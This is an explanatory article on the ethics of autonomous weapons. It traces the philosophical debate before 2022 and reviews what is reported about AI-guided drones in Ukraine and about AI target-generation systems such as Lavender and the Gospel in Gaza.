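# How the wars in Ukraine and Gaza changed the ethics of autonomous weapons

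## What did the ethics of autonomous weapons argue before 2022?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The study of the ethics of such weapons is a young branch of military ethics. Much of it starts from *Killer Robots* (2007), an article the philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote when armed drones had become routine in Iraq and the United States Army was planning ground forces that journalists described as a "robot army". Over the next fifteen years, philosophers, lawyers and engineers argued about whether a machine may choose whom to kill and who would answer for its mistakes.

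The argument soon spread beyond universities. In 2009 Sparrow and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for talks on a prohibition. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) brought the demand to a wider public. Christof Heyns, the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, asked states in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) to suspend work on parts of the technology until they had agreed on a policy.

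### The terms

The definition above is close to the one Heyns used, which the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch had both accepted. The word "autonomous" misleads people, and Heyns warned that it implies nothing like free will. Engineers call a machine automatic if it runs a fixed routine in a closed space, as a dishwasher does. An autonomous system works in open surroundings and reacts to whatever its sensors pick up, so nobody can fully foresee what it will do.

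Armed forces divide an attack into steps called the targeting cycle, or in military slang the "kill chain". The steps run from finding a possible target through checking and approving it to striking and assessing the result. The US Air Force's version has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) counted a system as autonomous if it performs the "target" or the "engage" step without direct human control. He included systems spread across several machines, such as a computer that takes images from a drone in one place and directs a missile from another.

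A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot fire until a person has decided on that attack, as with the American Predator and Reaper drones, whose remote crews choose every target. A human *on the loop* supervises a system that can find and attack targets by itself, and can stop it. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA in early 2022, the philosopher Erich Riesen gave the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, in one of its settings, as an example. His example of a weapon with the human *out of the loop* was Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it finds an enemy radar and attacks it. Heyns pointed out that a human on the loop may in effect be out of it, because the machine may decide in nanoseconds, on information its supervisor cannot see.

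Decision-support tools analyse data and recommend, rank or nominate targets, but they fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a human formally decides on the attack. When such a tool produces lists of people or buildings to strike, this is called target generation. The human's approval can still be nominal, meaning that the procedure requires it but it cannot change the outcome. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias, and an officer may have too little time or information to do anything else.

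Diplomats and campaigners used the phrase "meaningful human control" to demand that humans have enough knowledge, time and power to be the ones who decide an attack. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz listed what most proposed definitions include. The operator makes a conscious and informed choice, knows the target, the system and the setting, is trained, and can step in while there is still time. The system itself has to be predictable and properly tested. States had debated the matter under a UN weapons convention since 2013, and Schwarz found that they agreed humans should keep meaningful or appropriate control but were unclear about what that would require of any particular system.

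Three rules from the law of war come up throughout. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians, including the choice of weapon. Philosophers place these rules under *jus in bello*, the morality of how a war is fought, which they distinguish from *jus ad bellum*, the morality of going to war at all.

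### The objections

Sparrow argues that using a sufficiently autonomous weapon is wrong because nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. He holds that fighting justly requires that someone can bear it, because an army that kills when nobody is answerable treats its enemies "like vermin".

Sparrow defended the second premise by considering each party that might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer of the weapon's limits, and a machine that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Officers already answer for shells that land off target, but a shell does not pick its target, and the more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to punish the commanding officer for its choice. Punishing the machine itself would make sense only if it could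 suffer in a way that moves us. Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who acts on his own decisions and is not fully under his commander's control, yet is not a fit object of blame. This problem became known as the *responsibility gap*, in which a machine's behaviour causes a wrongful death and no human can fairly be held responsible. Heyns added a legal version. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known that it was coming, and Heyns doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to be liable under that test.

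The *dignity objection* holds that being killed on a machine's decision wrongs the victim, even if the victim was a legitimate target. Asaro based it on the rules of war, which he read as requiring a person to deliberate before taking a life, as well as to distinguish fighters from civilians. An officer can pass that duty only to another responsible human, so nobody may delegate the decision to a machine, however few mistakes it makes. Asaro treated whether a computer could reach an acceptable error rate as an empirical question, separate from the moral question of whether it ought to decide at all. Heyns also put the moral question first. He argued that a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost, including enemy fighters' lives, and that if machines may not kill in principle, no level of technical skill can make it acceptable. Other philosophers built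 the objection on Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war a person must treat the enemy as a subject, someone to whom the attack is addressed. On this view, a machine's attack lacks the relationship that distinguishes killing in war from extermination.

A third objection was that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters, as the law requires of attackers, so their use is unlawful. Human Rights Watch stated without qualification that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable of meeting international humanitarian law standards". The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) ended his study of autonomous robot warfare by setting out a route to prohibition. Heyns drew on Sharkey's earlier work on the limits of sensors, and added that a robot would struggle to recognise a soldier who was wounded or about to surrender. His example of a hard case was telling a civilian holding a large piece of metal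 from a fighter in plain clothes.

Asaro explained why better cameras might not be enough for autonomous weapons to follow the laws of war. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause serious enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. Each of these conditions depends on intentions and circumstances. Proportionality is even harder to assess, because lawyers explain it through notions like "good faith" and the judgement of a reasonable commander.

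The last objection concerns *jus ad bellum*. Heyns argued that people hold back from war because they do not want to die, lose people they love, or kill. In his view, robots weaken all three reasons for the side that owns them, so governments with robots will fight more readily. Even if each war then killed fewer people, he wrote, the total over all wars could rise. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey 2012) describes robots as the latest step in a long history of weapons that separate fighters from their enemies, from stones and bows to cannon and bombers.

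### The defences

The best-known defender of autonomous weapons was the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed in a 2009 book that engineers could translate the rules of war into software. An "ethical governor" would check each planned attack against those rules and block any that broke them. Arkin argued that human soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and confusion. A robot has none of these, and because it is expendable, it can take risks that nobody would ask of a soldier. If robots therefore broke the rules less often than soldiers do, armies would have reason to prefer them.

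Heyns, who was no advocate of these weapons, set out this case in detail. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot to save himself, while a robot can move closer and fire only if fired upon. Robots do not take revenge and, as he put it, "do not rape". He also recorded the view that armies might have a duty to use machines if they could comply with the law better than humans, as some human rights groups had said of precision bombs. The argument depends heavily on what the machines are compared with, and Arkin's side compared them with how human troops actually behave, which is often badly.

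The most quoted argument based on protecting one's own troops is Bradley Strawser's 2010 defence of remotely piloted aircraft. As Riesen reports it, Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk is that a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal risk that it can avoid. If a war is just and a drone can do a pilot's job without significant loss of capability, the military is therefore obliged to use the drone. Strawser did not extend this conclusion to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override his principle.

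Riesen wanted to remove the exemption. He argued that soldiers and drone crews also suffer trauma and guilt, and that a state should protect them from these as well as from death. He saw no responsibility gap, because blame for a wrongful killing would move from a young recruit to the companies that built and tested the weapon and the bodies that set its permitted error rate. He replied to the objection that autonomous weapons make war easier by saying that it applies to any technology that makes fighting safer, and that how much it matters is a question of fact. He concluded that the moral reasons for developing such weapons were strong enough to make a ban premature, but not that armies should field them at once.

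### Arguments about machines nobody had

Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine knows they are surrendering, but it might have decided that guarding prisoners is too great a burden, or it might want revenge for destroyed robots. Sparrow asked who should be tried for the war crime.

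Much of the early literature reasoned from invented cases. Hellström (2012), in *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, assigned blame in "hypothetical war scenarios" with and without robots. Riesen compared a lone commander with a panel of ethicists, civilians and officers, all deciding on an invented drone strike. Asaro wrote in 2012 that autonomous weapons "do not exist and are not being used", and Heyns wrote the next year that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy.

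Weapons with some autonomy already existed. Landmines explode without anyone's decision, ships carry guns that shoot down missiles automatically, and Harpy had been hunting radars for years. Asaro treated mines and automatic defences as precursors of autonomous weapons. Sparrow said that weapons that merely steer themselves after launch raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Harpy was autonomous by Riesen's definition, but it looks for radars, not people. There was no agreed example of the main worry, a machine that picks out human beings in a place where civilians live.

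Ethicists addressed autonomous weapons before they were deployed partly by choice. Heyns explained that little is known about a technology's risks before it exists, but once it exists, vested interests may prevent its control. He thought states' best chance to act might come before deployment.

Nearly every argument was conditional. Sparrow stayed "agnostic" about how autonomous any weapon could truly be, and asked what would follow if some were very autonomous. If a weapon's behaviour stays within what its commander can foresee, Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise. The objection from competence and Arkin's defence both needed error rates for machines in combat and for human soldiers in the same conditions. Riesen's case applied to weapons that match the average performance of systems with a human in the loop. Asaro complained that his opponents were predicting the abilities of technologies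 that did not exist, "measured against a metric that does not yet exist". Heyns thought a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy the law, while one that must interpret people's conduct in a city might not.

The dignity objection depended least on how well the weapons performed, since its defenders would hold to it even if the machines made no mistakes. But it still assumed that the machine makes the decision to kill. If the same weapon is described as a tool that an officer uses to kill people whose identity he does not know, much as a missile crew does, it is less clear that the human decision is missing.

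Some forecasts were specific enough to be tested in a war. Sparrow expected the radio link between a weapon and its operator to be the weak point. He thought enemies would attack it, so weapons that could operate without it would survive better, and once one state had such weapons, every other state would have a powerful incentive to get them too. He therefore thought that keeping a human in charge of each shot would solve the problem only temporarily.

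### The few who looked at the process

A minority of writers, and some of the main ones in passing, noticed that the ethical problems might begin before anyone fires. Sparrow spent a page on fighter pilots whose displays show computer-generated icons marked friend or foe. The pilot pulls the trigger but relies on the computer's identification, and Sparrow asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the computer is wrong. He thought a version of his problem about responsibility arises even when humans make the final decision.

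Asaro thought a human in the process was necessary but far from sufficient. He answered Arkin that if a program can tell civilians from fighters better than a soldier can, it should advise the soldier and leave the decision with him. But he also described how easy it would be to seat a poorly trained person before a screen that streams a list of targets, with a button to authorise each strike. Such a person "may be no better than an automaton", he wrote, and designing a system that puts people in that position is itself irresponsible.

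Later writers discussed the point at more length. In 2019 The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* considered decision-support systems and autonomous weapons together. Schwarz went further and argued that the "killer robot" is better understood as a data infrastructure with a weapon attached, and that the hard moral questions lie in the mundane back-end work of selecting targets. Her examples were existing American programmes. Project Maven, running since 2017, applies machine learning to drone footage to find and track possible targets. The army's ATLAS project aimed to let tank crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand, by presenting a list of "objects of interest" from which a human chooses. The Pentagon stressed that a person would still pull the trigger. Schwarz replied that software which filters what people see,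 and hurries them, also shapes how they decide, so making the final click does not guarantee that they are in control.

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza then gave the debate cases to consider. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both sides came to rely on drones and on jamming, the radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its operator. Developers responded with terminal guidance, which lets a drone steer itself to a target in the last stretch of its flight, usually after a human has picked the target. In Gaza, after October 2023, journalists reported that Israeli forces were using software to generate lists of people and buildings to strike, with officers approving the results. The Israeli military disputes important parts of those reports.

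## What have AI-guided drones done in Ukraine?

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine have steered themselves into targets that a human pilot had already marked. Both armies routinely use this technique, called terminal guidance. In a much smaller number of reported cases, the software chose the target. Ukrainian investigators believe that a Russian drone of this second kind killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

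### Why drones began to steer themselves

The typical drone of this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera and crashes into the target, where it explodes. Factories produce drones like these cheaply and in huge numbers. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and the officials said the armed forces' central goal was to take their own people out of direct combat.

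An FPV drone needs radio for video and the pilot's commands. Pavlov and Hunder (2025) reported for Reuters in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that by late 2025 jamming was so dense that large numbers of drones on both sides fell before reaching their targets. CSIS estimated that only about 10 to 20 per cent of strikes succeeded when a pilot steered manually the whole way, so a crew might use eight or nine drones on one target.

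Jamming has no effect on fibre-optic drones because they communicate with the pilot through a thin trailing cable instead of by radio. Russia was the first to use them in large numbers, starting in mid-2024. Russian units have also used networks of drones that relay each other's signals. Both methods keep the pilot in control until the drone hits.

Ukraine put more of its effort into software that can complete an attack after the pilot loses contact with the drone. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, an October 2026 explainer in the Hindustan Times, adds that such software is also useful because a drone flying without a link does not reveal its operator's location.

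### What the software does and what people still do

The label "AI-guided" covers several functions, which Ukrainian companies often develop and sell separately.

Some drone software navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, so the drone can find its way when satellite navigation fails. A person still sets the destination. Other software picks out shapes in the video that resemble the tanks or trucks in its training examples, and a person decides whether to attack them. Terminal guidance, which soldiers call "last-mile autonomy", steers the drone to a particular object once a person has marked it. Software can also select which of the objects it recognises to attack, in which case people have chosen only the place and the kinds of object to look for.

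Only the ability to select its own targets makes a drone an autonomous weapon. A drone with that ability can look identical to one without it, because the two may differ only in their software.

Even terminal guidance reduces the pilot's control, because nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained that the software compares the camera image with stored examples and adjusts the drone's course, but does not "understand" the situation.

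### When the operator picks the target

In November 2025 a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about a recent attack on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. The system he used locks onto the image of a target and can keep the drone flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Reuters did not report whether his link failed on that flight, so the claim that he would otherwise have missed depends on his own judgement.

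In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), published in October, a reporter watched the same function in a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose autonomous drones dozens of military units already use. The pilot flew a drone towards a dilapidated car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car, and a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 metres at most. The head of the test team said that humans select the target, as the pilot did in this demonstration. The test was easy, with only one car on an open road, and the drone carried no explosive.

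The division of labour between pilot and software is less neat than the demonstration suggests. Mex said the system he used had a memory of things like motorcycles and cars. If he sets his marker while a car is still two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts to the car. Software trained on categories of object therefore helps determine exactly what the pilot has marked.

Ukrainian crews use terminal guidance against other drones too. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) describes interceptors that chase Shaheds, the uncrewed long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The operator locks onto the Shahed, and the interceptor flies itself the rest of the way despite jamming, bad weather or the operator's mistakes.

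### When the operator picks the site and the software picks the aim point

On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing Russian Molniya drones flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukraine's state news agency first counted two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), and the third death came later.

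The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. It relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises why they believed that no pilot was flying:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group transmitted a radio signal.
- Inside the drones, investigators found a small Nvidia computer, a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars.
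- The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. Experts could look at the terrain images it used to stay on course, and at code that showed what kinds of object it had learned to attack.

The investigators worked out the likely sequence from this. An operator programs the drone to fly to a petrol station. As it gets close, the software searches for something it was trained to recognise, probably propane tanks, and steers the drone towards it.

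Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own and said that it does not sell them in Russia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The Times's reporters photographed the computers inside two other Russian drones that had come down largely intact, but they published no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of what that drone's software did therefore comes only from Ukrainian officials and experts.

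The Insider reports that the drone failed to steer around a building near the petrol station, so the deaths do not seem to have come from the software choosing a bad target. A drone could have hit the same building even if its operator had marked a propane tank by hand.

Whether this was an autonomous weapon depends on whether the target was the petrol station, which a person chose, or the tank, which the software chose. Hindustan Times takes the second view and writes that the operators designated no target. It also cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which says that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The Zaporizhzhia drone only just fits that description, since its operators knew what they were attacking to within a few dozen metres. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this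 was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians.

### When the operator picks only an area

An area-hunting drone flies to a stretch of ground and attacks whatever matches its programmed categories. People decide where and when it flies, but not which particular vehicle or soldier it attacks.

Russia was reportedly flying AI-guided drones by May 2025. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes a swarm of six that a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert observed on 18 May. Their wings were painted different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. Drones of this type reportedly navigate by the terrain below, detect, classify and select targets by themselves, and can strike without an operator's approval. Russian forces were launching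 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six.

The institute does not name the drone, but its description fits the V2U, a Russian drone. The institute says the drone has an Nvidia computer for processing video, and Ukrainian intelligence says it has found an Nvidia computer in the V2U. These reports cover what the drone can do and how often Russia launched it, but they do not link it to any particular death.

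In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about the best-known Ukrainian case, a test about two years earlier near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets by itself. "Whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead," he said.

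If the account is true, this is the clearest case of area hunting in the war, because nobody had chosen any of the people who died, but the evidence is poor. Accounts of the toll range from two soldiers, in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), to several soldiers and a truck, on dev.ua. The Slovenian news site Siol.net, in *Potrjeno* (2026), reports that the drones had no video cameras. That is hard to reconcile with software that searches for targets, and it may mean only that the drones recorded nothing. Other drones flew over the area afterwards and found dead Russian soldiers. The scene looked like the aftermath of ordinary Ukrainian drone strikes, so the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. This is weak evidence, because piloted drones were killing soldiers on the same front.

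Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones were not his company's. In August, Gerald Mako noted in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to. By all accounts, the test happened once. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that one academic had concluded the army must have learned that it fights better with humans in the loop. That is a guess, but it would explain why nobody seems to have repeated the test at the time.

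Ukraine has since returned to the idea. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. By late August there were no reports of deaths from those tests. In May 2025, as minister for digital transformation, Fedorov had announced a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and can find, identify and strike targets on its own. The Institute for the Study of War thought it unclear how autonomous the system was.

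People who work on these weapons also use the word "autonomous" in different ways. An expert whom UNN interviewed in 2026 said it was still too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons, but he described a drone that searches for and identifies a target by itself after an operator guides it to an area. By the definition used here, that drone is an autonomous weapon if it then attacks without human approval.

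### How well the guidance works

According to CSIS, drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it. CSIS uses the term to include the final approach to the target. It says that one or two drones with this capability can do the work of eight or nine without it, and that a new operator can learn the system in half an hour to a day. The Fourth Law claims a smaller improvement for its own module, which it says raises hit rates two to five times.

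Both sets of numbers come largely from people who make, sell or buy the systems. CSIS also found that a hit often meant landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not necessarily on it. The figures are still plausible as a measure of how much jamming had reduced hit rates. If most drones are lost because the link fails, software that needs no link will help a great deal even if it aims only moderately well.

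The institute's June 2025 review was much more sceptical, finding that neither army had used AI-enabled drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. Russia had introduced automatic lock-on in late 2023 with the Lancet-3 attack drone. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such systems for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

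CSIS had reported that software could recognise targets at an average of one kilometre in combat, and at two kilometres in good conditions. The two claims may describe different drones and cameras, and either one is probably wrong for many of the AI drones in use.

Because AI guidance was unreliable, both armies turned to drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. A Ukrainian company commander said in 2025 that his forces were concentrating on them. The drones are simple and could be built in large numbers immediately, and a person guides them all the way to the target.

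By September 2026 Ukraine was testing drones for the weaknesses the manufacturer had described. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a trial held by the defence ministry and Brave1, a government body that supports defence companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

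This is progress on moving targets, but the pass mark allowed one miss in three, and the drones were larger than many of those used at the front. Censor.NET's account of the test conditions mentions no jamming, decoys or camouflage. The trial also did not require the software to choose among several vehicles or tell a soldier from a civilian.

Software that selects its own targets appears to do worse. In early December 2026 Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, said Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and larger Geran drones against Kyiv. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), which relays his remarks to the BBC, adds that automatic target recognition was still making a significant number of errors. At a webinar earlier in the year, Bondar said technology for flying drones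 with little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

### How many drones use it

In 2024 Ukraine began to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By November 2025 it had introduced dozens of AI guidance systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones, while Russia and Ukraine were each producing several million drones a year. By September 2026 Ukrainian units were using more than 70 different systems based on AI and computer vision.

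The defence ministry also announced in September that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since the start of the year, though Censor.NET's report of the announcement gives no absolute number. Over the same nine months, the missions of all kinds that Ukrainian forces logged in Mission Control, their digital reporting system, rose more than ninefold, from about 196,000 a month to more than 1.8 million, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). Much of that growth must come from units that had only just started using the system. If the ministry counted AI-guided hits from the same records, some of the tenfold rise may reflect better record-keeping.

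AI guidance has clearly become ordinary since 2024, but most Ukrainian drones probably still lack it, since the ministry said in September that it still needed to be scaled up. Drones that select their own targets are even rarer, and the public evidence for them is a few Russian types and a handful of Ukrainian tests.

### Ukraine's rule that a human decides

Ukraine's stated policy is that a human, not AI, must make any decision to strike. Officials repeated it at the London press conference where Kokhanovskyy disclosed the Terminator test. They said Ukraine prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack on a human target, and that keeping operators in charge reduces the risk of hitting Ukrainian troops or civilians.

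A ban on AI in the final stage makes sense only if it applies to the choice of target, so that a person must look at a specific vehicle or soldier and decide to attack it before the software takes over. Taken literally, the ban would outlaw terminal guidance, which the defence ministry is buying as fast as it can. CSIS found no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in Ukrainian law or policy, so it is hard to say exactly what the ban covers.

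The ministry has described human control loosely. It said of its guidance systems in September 2026 that a human makes "the decision to use it", and RBC-Ukraine similarly reported that soldiers would decide on each mission whether to switch the function on. The loose wording matters little for terminal guidance, because the pilot has to pick the target anyway. It matters a great deal for an area-hunting drone, because a soldier who launches one has decided to use it without verifying any target.

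Companies differ in how they apply the rule. Irina Terekh, the head of Fire Point, which makes long-range drones, told UNN that her company uses both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements, and that she thinks a person should make the final decision. CSIS expected Ukraine to move towards on-the-loop supervision in time. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that officials were already discussing with defence companies how to relax the ban. The Crimea tests that Fedorov described would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of it.

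The companies' main argument for relaxing human control is speed. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that his current drones are "just sort of calculators", but that drones might designate their own targets some years from now. He said machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days. If Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, he argued, Ukraine will have lost. Lee expects Russia to produce more Geran drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027, and says Russia wants to build AI into both to get past Ukrainian air defences.

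## What is known about AI target generation in Gaza?

The Israeli military acknowledges that it used software in Gaza to produce targets quickly. It disputes how far its officers relied on that software, and it denies using AI to identify individuals as militants. Much of what outsiders know comes from two investigations that +972 Magazine, a left-leaning Israeli outlet, published with its sister publication Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) described a system that recommends buildings to bomb, and Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (April 2024) described one that lists people as potential targets.

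The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded by bombing Gaza much more heavily than in its earlier wars there. By 23 November it had killed about 14,800 Palestinians, including roughly 6,000 children and 4,000 women, according to Gaza's Hamas-run media office. +972 Magazine wrote that the office's figures were close to Israeli estimates.

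### The three systems

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military named it publicly on 2 November 2023 and said it "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An intelligence analyst vets the recommendations, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the "target bank", a stock of targets for later strikes. A former military leader who worked on the systems said image recognition could spot tiny changes in years of satellite pictures, such as signs of a buried rocket launcher, and do a week's work in 30 minutes.

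Abraham's sources said Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target. Developers trained Lavender on data about known members, and it looks for the same traits in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" of this kind. The book's examples of suspicious traits include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

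Where's Daddy? tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, usually the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

The Gospel and Lavender generate possible targets, which is the first step of the targeting cycle, and Where's Daddy? tracks them. Abraham's sources also described a program that estimated how many civilians were in a house. People were responsible for the remaining steps, so Human Rights Watch concluded that these decision-support tools are not autonomous weapons.

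### The figures and who gave them

Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. He identified them by an initial at most. The Guardian also reported on Lavender, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

The best-known figure, given by four of the sources, is 37,000, the number of Palestinians Lavender marked as suspected militants. A senior officer, B., said that the system reached that number "at its peak" and that the total kept changing with the score officers required. The figure is therefore the maximum length of the list, not a direct measure of how many people the army attacked or killed. Later writers have been less precise. A legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy cites +972 for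 "at least 37,000" targets, presenting the maximum as a minimum.

The figure of 20 seconds comes only from B., an officer describing his own routine, and it does not cover senior commanders. He said he spent about that long on each person, dozens of times a day, to make sure that the voice on the phone was a man's. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Other sources agreed that the voice check was the only one officers had to make to confirm that a suspected junior militant was the right target. B. added that permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", meaning the civilian deaths the army expected.

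The error rate of about 10 per cent comes from the army's own test. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. If the checkers were right, a sample that size can estimate the error rate to within a few points, but only for the list as it stood then. B. said that on days without targets the army attacked people with lower scores. At times it also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold adds weaker matches, so the error rate on the longest lists was probably above 10 per cent.

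A rough calculation supports this. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were militants, it had correctly identified about 33,300. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, so Lavender would have had to find all of them and about 3,000 other militants. Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for the difference, as could a loose definition of membership, which some of Abraham's sources complained about.

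The test also covered only whether Lavender had picked the right person. A strike could miss a correctly identified target, because officers did not always check that he was still at home. Three sources said they had witnessed a case in which the army bombed a family's house and the target turned out not to be there.

The sources disagree about how many civilians the army allowed its officers to kill along with each junior militant. One said the limit was 20 in the first weeks, and another said 15. B. said it was 15 in the first week, dropped to five, and then rose again. A., who worked in a target operation room, said 20 was the policy for most of his service. The limits for senior commanders were much higher. B. said officers knew they would kill more than 100 civilians when they bombed a battalion commander on 2 December. Another source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths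 to kill a brigade commander, Ayman Nofal, in October. For comparison, Abraham quotes Peter Gersten, an American general who fought Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, as saying that the limit for a low-level commander there was typically zero.

It is also unclear how long the army used Lavender this way. E., another officer, said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. Another source said that a few weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza, officers began tracking everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the army stopped most of these strikes just as it gave Lavender its largest role. Abraham does not resolve the contradiction. His sources said that by the time he published, the army was no longer generating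 large numbers of junior targets to bomb in their homes.

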